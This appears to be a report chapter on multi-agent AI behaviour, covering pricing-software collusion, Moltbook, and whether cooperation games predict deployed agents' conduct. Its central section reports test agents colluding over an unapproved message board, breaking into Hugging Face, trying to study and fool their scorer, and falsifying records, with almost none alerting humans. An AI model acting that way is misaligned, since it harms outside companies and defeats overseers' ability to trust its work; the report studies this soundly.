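Laboratory experiments have shown that pricing programs can keep prices high without being instructed to collude. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they inferred it from structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in aspects of pricing that the software would probably alter. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its price many times a day may have adopted the software. Most of the breaks came at around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, though some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

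Simply comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead, because an owner might buy it when business was already improving and margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters decision is less likely to reflect conditions at one site.

Adoption increased margins, and Clark and Ershov (2023) report that the increase was larger in competitive markets. Their article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarises the version of the study that a journal had accepted. In a draft from December 2020, Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. In a working paper from the same year, they put that rise at 28 per cent, which would turn a margin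 of 8 cents a litre into about 10.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. As in the laboratory, if the programs responded quickly to any price cut, neither station would gain much by undercutting the other. Alternatively, both stations may have bought their software from one supplier, which coordinated their prices. The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not observe the programs at work, so the evidence that margins rose is stronger than the evidence for how the programs raised them.

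Programs can also do damage that benefits none of their owners. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs reacted to falling prices by selling or withdrawing from the market, which pushed prices down further. This feedback could occur without any program being designed to cause harm or to coordinate with the others.

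### The attack on Hugging Face

In the clearest case of advanced agents cooperating against people's wishes, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released these agents to customers, but nobody had designed how they interacted.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. METR, which evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident.

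The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

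Agents that were stuck noticed traces of other agents in a shared service that supplied software and started leaving messages there. One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They gained access to some of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code.

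The agents soon divided up the work. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also named owners for shared files, asked others to hold off or veto a plan, and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

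These arrangements sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another expressed alarm that someone had changed a shared file despite its request to leave the file alone.

Each agent had its own task, so sharing a discovery often helped others more than it helped the agent that made it. This resembles a public-goods game, in which some reasoning models have contributed nothing. METR noticed no such free-riding here. Some agents even ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success so that others would learn how the test was scored. The agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers with little computing budget left and pressured those that hesitated.

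The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already failed. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it decided the risk to its task was too high. Still, agents gave a lot of help to others that could not repay them.

### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had concluded from the paper describing the test that an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. They hoped that Hugging Face had information about this scorer.

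METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

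The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30. OpenAI instead says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going, although METR did not have time to check the classification closely. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer in order to fool it undermines people's ability to judge its work, while one that steals answers is cheating on a single test.

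OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

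### Collusion, shared error or teamwork

The incident fits the definition of collusion used by Hammond and colleagues, with one adjustment. They describe agents that cooperate when people want them to compete, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to work independently, but cooperation defeats the purpose of the arrangement in both cases. The agents also tried to deceive the scorer. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the examples it found were small tests. Neither report found much sign that agents were trying to hide from human reviewers.

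The agents chose Hugging Face as a target because they all acted on the same false belief about the scorer. About 95 per cent of them ran on the same internal research model. Telling them how the scoring worked might have removed their reason for this attack, but they would still have been willing to break into a company's systems when they thought it would help.

That willingness may have come partly from training for ordinary teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to using channels it had not approved. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such channels. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, became much more common.

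The agents therefore colluded, and teamwork and shared error help explain why. The incident also shows a weakness in the hope that cooperative AI systems would restrain a dangerous one. These agents helped strangers, as Hendrycks and his co-author had recommended, but the strangers were other agents. Many of them treated the message board as an authority, and the messages on it mostly encouraged the attack. Agents from different developers might have been less willing to join in.

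The evidence has important gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the model lied. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where METR's report notes it. The basic facts are better supported than the figures about motives, because they rest on a large collection of messages and on OpenAI's separate investigation.

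### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to show agents organising themselves on a much larger scale. They appeared to found a religion, invent a secret language and declare hostility to humanity. The forum claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or one for every 88 agents. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

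Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate what agents posted on their own from what people told them to post. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person telling it to post would make those intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average.

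An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. An agent that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average interval, 4 hours, but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li counted anything below 0.5 as autonomous and anything above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

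Li also traced six widely reported phenomena to the first accounts that posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The religion, the talk of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency all started with accounts that posted irregularly. Affectionate references to "my human" echoed the forum's instructions to agents. Four accounts, apparently part of a coordinated bot farm, wrote about a third of all comments, almost entirely on one day.

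The exact percentages are uncertain. An agent may post irregularly because its owner turns off the computer at night, and a person can write an agent's instructions and then leave it to post on schedule. Li found no significant link between an account's timing and either its promotional content or its owner's characteristics, so the method depends mainly on one check, based on a 44-hour shutdown of the forum after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share was unusually high over the next few days and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

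*Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that public traces alone cannot show how much people were prompting the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users, which is hard to defend given the security flaw. Li's results are enough to discredit the viral stories as evidence of spontaneous organisation, but they do not reliably measure how much of the forum was human-directed.

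*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. They showed little emotional reciprocity and seldom held real conversations. Li found that only about 1 per cent of connections were mutual, meaning that each agent had commented on the other's posts, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) notes that it has no comparison with a human forum discussing the same subjects, so it cannot show which patterns are peculiar to agents.

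Moltbook may matter more as a way for attacks to spread. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also work as personal assistants and programmers, so an agent that picks up a malicious instruction on the forum might act on it while working for its owner. Li cites a study that found attempts to plant such instructions in 2.6 per cent of the forum's content, though this figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

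### What field evidence can and cannot settle

The participation rate in the Hugging Face attack varies greatly depending on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of the total. Neither figure predicts what another group would do, because the agents influenced one another and the attack is therefore closer to a single observation than to 700. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's agents, but calculating its rate would require knowing how many groups did not set one up.

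It is also hard to say what would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to a message board but decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased the messages, and then restarted its tests. The agents were communicating again the next day, so erasing the messages was not enough. Stopping the tests, removing the impossible tasks or isolating the agents properly might each have worked.

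OpenAI later tried to answer part of this question with an experiment. When a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and it doesn't show whether hundreds of agents would organise. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which seems a fair description.

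The petrol study provides better evidence of whether the software caused the effect and how large the effect was, because it compares many markets, including some where only one rival had adopted the software. Researchers could study agents based on language models in the same way if companies recorded when they started using them and tracked changes in prices, failed deals and complaints.

None of these cases is a damaging conflict between frontier agents acting for different principals. The agents at OpenAI harmed an outside company, and their disagreements with each other were mostly about how to pursue a shared aim. This is only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare, because many would leave no visible trace. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for something and a seller would accept 80, but their agents fail to agree. The buyer and seller learn only that there was no deal, not that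 they have lost 20 between them. Researchers could detect such losses in a trial like the one proposed earlier for AI mediators, because they would know both sides' limits.

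## Whether results from games predict behaviour in high-stakes use

How useful games and simulations are for judging high-stakes use depends on their external validity, the degree to which their results hold outside the test. Researchers can measure this by observing the same people or models in a game and in the situation it is meant to represent. Economists have done this with people and mostly found weak links between behaviour in the two settings. Few such comparisons exist for AI agents.

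### Human players outside the laboratory

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), the economists Levitt and List argue that laboratory games may make people look kinder than they are. They assume that a person weighs money against conscience:

Utility = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect of an action *a* on the person's wealth, and M is the action's moral value to them. The stakes are *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and *s* is how closely others are watching. Suppose a player gains 5 in money by cheating, but feels guilt and embarrassment equivalent to losing 8 if an experimenter is watching and only 3 if nobody is. The player will be honest in the laboratory but will cheat outside it when nobody is watching.

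In List's laboratory experiment, sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. He then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. When a dealer believed that the buyer could not check a card's quality or was unlikely to return, paying more hardly improved the card.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people for a broader comparison of behaviour in games and outside them. Participants played seven games for real money, such as dividing £10 with a stranger or paying into a shared fund. On another day, as each participant left the laboratory, an assistant made one of five staged requests: help with some boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to one of two charities or to the laboratory itself.

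One of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Each situation had only 44 to 73 participants, so the study could easily have missed weak relationships, but it would probably have detected a strong and general one. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, so players were fairly consistent from game to game, but their choices were of little use for predicting their behaviour outside the games.

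The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), adds a review of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in that review was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez also showed how to improve a game's predictions. They compared four versions of a game about giving away €5 with what the same people later gave a charity collector on campus:

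| Version of the game | Correlation with later donation |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Share €5 earned by working with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Hand earned money to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came when players had earned the money. But the changes did not help predict whether the same people would later look up volunteering opportunities. Researchers made the game better at predicting one behaviour by copying the circumstances in which it occurs, which they can do only if they know in advance which circumstances matter.

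Results from games may predict what changes behaviour better than they predict who will behave well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do great results in the lab hold up in the field*, Mitchell (2012) compared the average size of psychological effects inside and outside the laboratory, using 217 pairs of results from 82 earlier reviews. The British Psychological Society gives the correlation between laboratory and field effects as about 0.7 overall and 0.53 in social psychology. In 14 per cent of cases, however, the effect reversed outside the laboratory.

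### The same game in different words and numbers

Context affects how language models play games, as it does with people. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people's rate of defection in a prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on whether it was called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates a similar effect for three language models in four games. Describing the same payoffs as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate relies on rates reconstructed from published results, not on a new experiment.

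Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changed only the numbers. Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves the game the same. For example, the threshold for cooperation calculated earlier would be (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still 0.5. A player interested only in its score should therefore play as before. Five commercial models played copies of themselves in 10,000 games of ten rounds, in five languages, with the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000:

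| Model | Cooperation at its lowest scale | Cooperation at its highest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the scales at which each model cooperated least and most. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another, so a ranking based on a single scale could be badly misleading.

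Behaviour changed most among the smallest payoffs, and raising payoffs from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect. The experiment is therefore not evidence that models behave worse when more is at stake. A larger number in a prompt also doesn't give a model more to lose. Real stakes can change how people behave, as Levitt and List show with an experiment in which raising the sum to share from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 per cent.

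Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini behaved as instructed on average, while Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. The game's story was a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but that would not explain why the effect changed with the payoffs.

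A model's score can be stable when researchers repeat a question and still change when they reorder the options. When Cobben and colleagues repeated a sample of their coordination-game tests with the same wording, models made their usual choice 92 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the options, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average from about 85 per cent, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

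### Whether tests of cooperation agree

The scores that Cobben and colleagues published for 15 models suggest that cooperation is not a single trait, because the models' ranking changes from game to game. The rank correlation is about 0.55 between the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, 0.46 between the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and only 0.1 between Chicken and Stag Hunt. Qwen3 8B, for instance, came last in Chicken and tied for first in Stag Hunt.

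These games come from one benchmark with one format, so differences in testing software cannot explain the disagreement. It may arise because Stag Hunt requires trust and Chicken requires a willingness to back down. An average over both games could hide a model's poor performance in one of them.

Li and colleagues compared how four safety benchmarks ranked 12 models, and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance. Their Kendall's W was 0.10, where identical rankings would score 1 and four random rankings would average 0.25. But the benchmarks covered three different risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents, and breaking rules to reach a goal. The result is a good reason to distrust a single score for "safety", but it does not show whether tests of cooperation agree.

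Agreement between tests would not be enough to show that they predict behaviour in real use, because results from games played by people agreed with each other and still failed to predict behaviour outside the games. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared models' scores in cooperation games with the same models' behaviour in realistic agent tasks.

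### What the games leave out

Without such a study, the best available approach is to consider how games differ from real use. Some differences make game scores overstate how well a system would behave in real use and others make them understate it, so subtracting a fixed amount from a score would not correct it.

Most games specify the payoff for each outcome. By contrast, an agent that buys supplies has to estimate what a failed deal would cost its owner, and it usually can't see the seller's costs. In tests by Cobben and colleagues, adding numerical payoffs to a story made several models less cooperative, so games with stated payoffs may understate cooperation in real use. These games may also miss conflicts that start when an agent misjudges the stakes.

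Two-player games can make cooperation look easier than it is in a large group. Suppose each agent independently cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and a single defection ruins the result. Two agents will succeed about 98 per cent of the time, but 100 agents only about 37 per cent.

Games are also short, while a deployed agent may work for weeks. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models' rates of refusing harmful requests shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once the text they worked from exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They also describe incidents in which an agent's software summarised its memory to save space and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. A ten-round game is too short to reveal either problem.

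The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in models' training data, so models may give the textbook answer instead of responding to the situation. Cobben and colleagues found a very high defection rate when they showed only payoffs, which fits this explanation. But most of the play recorded by Han and colleagues did not exactly match any of four well-known strategies, including tit for tat, so the models were not just reproducing those. Researchers could learn more by inventing games that no textbook discusses.

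A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. People do something similar. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which 55 per cent of players gave something away, compared with 88 per cent when the screen showed a picture of a pair of eyes. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of the samples, and in no more than 2 per cent for any one model. This is reassuring about their benchmark, but the method can detect recognition only when a model writes it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, discussed their test's scorer at length.

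A model in a game cooperates by naming an option, but a deployed agent has to carry out its decision with tools. Li and colleagues cite a study in which even the safest agent made tool-related errors 23.9 per cent of the time, so an agent that intends to honour an agreement may still pay the wrong account. A deployed agent also acts for a principal, whose instructions could have unexpected effects, as the word "selfish" did.

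Finally, few games include anyone trying to exploit the model. Levitt and List point out that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated parties design institutions to exploit other people's habits. AI agents will face this too. In one study cited by Li and colleagues, agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, were vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material they were given 24 to 47 per cent of the time. A good record with honest partners is no evidence that an agent would resist such an attack.

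### What 2,000 trials without a failure can show

Even a perfectly realistic test may miss rare failures. Suppose an agent gets through 2,000 independent trials without one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^2000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/2,000 = 0.15%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 0.15 per cent, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have produced a failure. Over a million interactions, however, a rate of 0.15 per cent still means 1,500 failures. Longer tests lower the bound slowly:

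| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation requires independent trials, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. If researchers run 20 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always answers a given scenario in the same way, they have in effect run 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14 per cent. The models that Cobben and colleagues tested usually repeated their choices, so they were close to this case.

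The bound also holds only if use resembles the test. Suppose one real interaction in 10,000 is a crisis, and the agent fails in half of all crises. A million interactions would include about 100 crises and 50 failures, but a test of 2,000 typical interactions would probably include no crises. A test of only crises would expose the problem within a few trials if the researchers had correctly guessed what a crisis would look like.

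The bound also does not show how failures will be distributed. A total of 1,500 failures could be small losses spread over a year, or 1,500 agents could fail at once, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

### What simple games are good for

These objections apply to using a game score as a forecast, but games can also be used to test theories. Levitt and List accept that an artificial setting can be the right place for a first test because it removes other influences, as in the experiments that changed one rule of a game at a time. Mitchell's comparison suggests that effects found this way often hold elsewhere, though some will be reversed.

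Research on pricing shows how games and field evidence can support each other. In laboratory experiments, pricing programs learned to keep prices high, which could explain why margins rose at German petrol stations where two rivals had both adopted pricing software. The stations used different programs from those in the experiments, so the experimental scores did not predict how any particular station would behave.

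A game, like a simulated society, can reveal a failure worth fixing even before anyone knows how common it is. For example, contracts made crashes more frequent in the game Chicken, so a developer planning to give agents binding contracts should check whether they have a similar effect in its own system. A good score is much less informative, because the model may do worse with different wording or payoffs, or against an adversary.

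### A study that would measure predictive value

A useful study would compare game scores with a specific kind of work, such as negotiating supply contracts for rival companies:

1. Researchers define failure in advance, for example as a negotiation that ends without a deal although both companies would have gained from one.
2. They test about 30 models in several games, varying the story, the size of the payoffs and the order of the options. Some versions add tools, a principal's instructions and private information, so that the games become more like the work in stages.
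3. They publish a prediction for each model, along with a rival prediction based only on its general capability.
4. The same models then negotiate for several weeks in a realistic simulated market, with many partners, some of them hostile. The researchers count the avoidable failures, as in the trial proposed earlier for AI mediators.
5. Companies that deploy any of the models share records of failed deals and disputes, which the researchers compare with the predictions.

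With thirty models, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, the average for people, it would need about 400 models, more than researchers could realistically find. Testing each model with many different prompts would not solve this, because results from the same model are not independent.

The study could answer a different question more precisely: whether remedies help as much in negotiations as they did in the games. Researchers could, for instance, give a random half of the negotiations a mediator, and they could run thousands of negotiations with only a few models. They should also repeat the comparison with larger sums of real money, because a score that predicts conduct in small deals may not predict it when the parties have much more to lose.

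Researchers would also have to work quickly, because companies withdraw models, as they did with two of the 15 in GT-HarmBench before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. Researchers should therefore check whether the relationship they find between game scores and field behaviour in one generation of models predicts the behaviour of the next. If it doesn't, a developer would need new field evidence for each generation before relying on its game scores.
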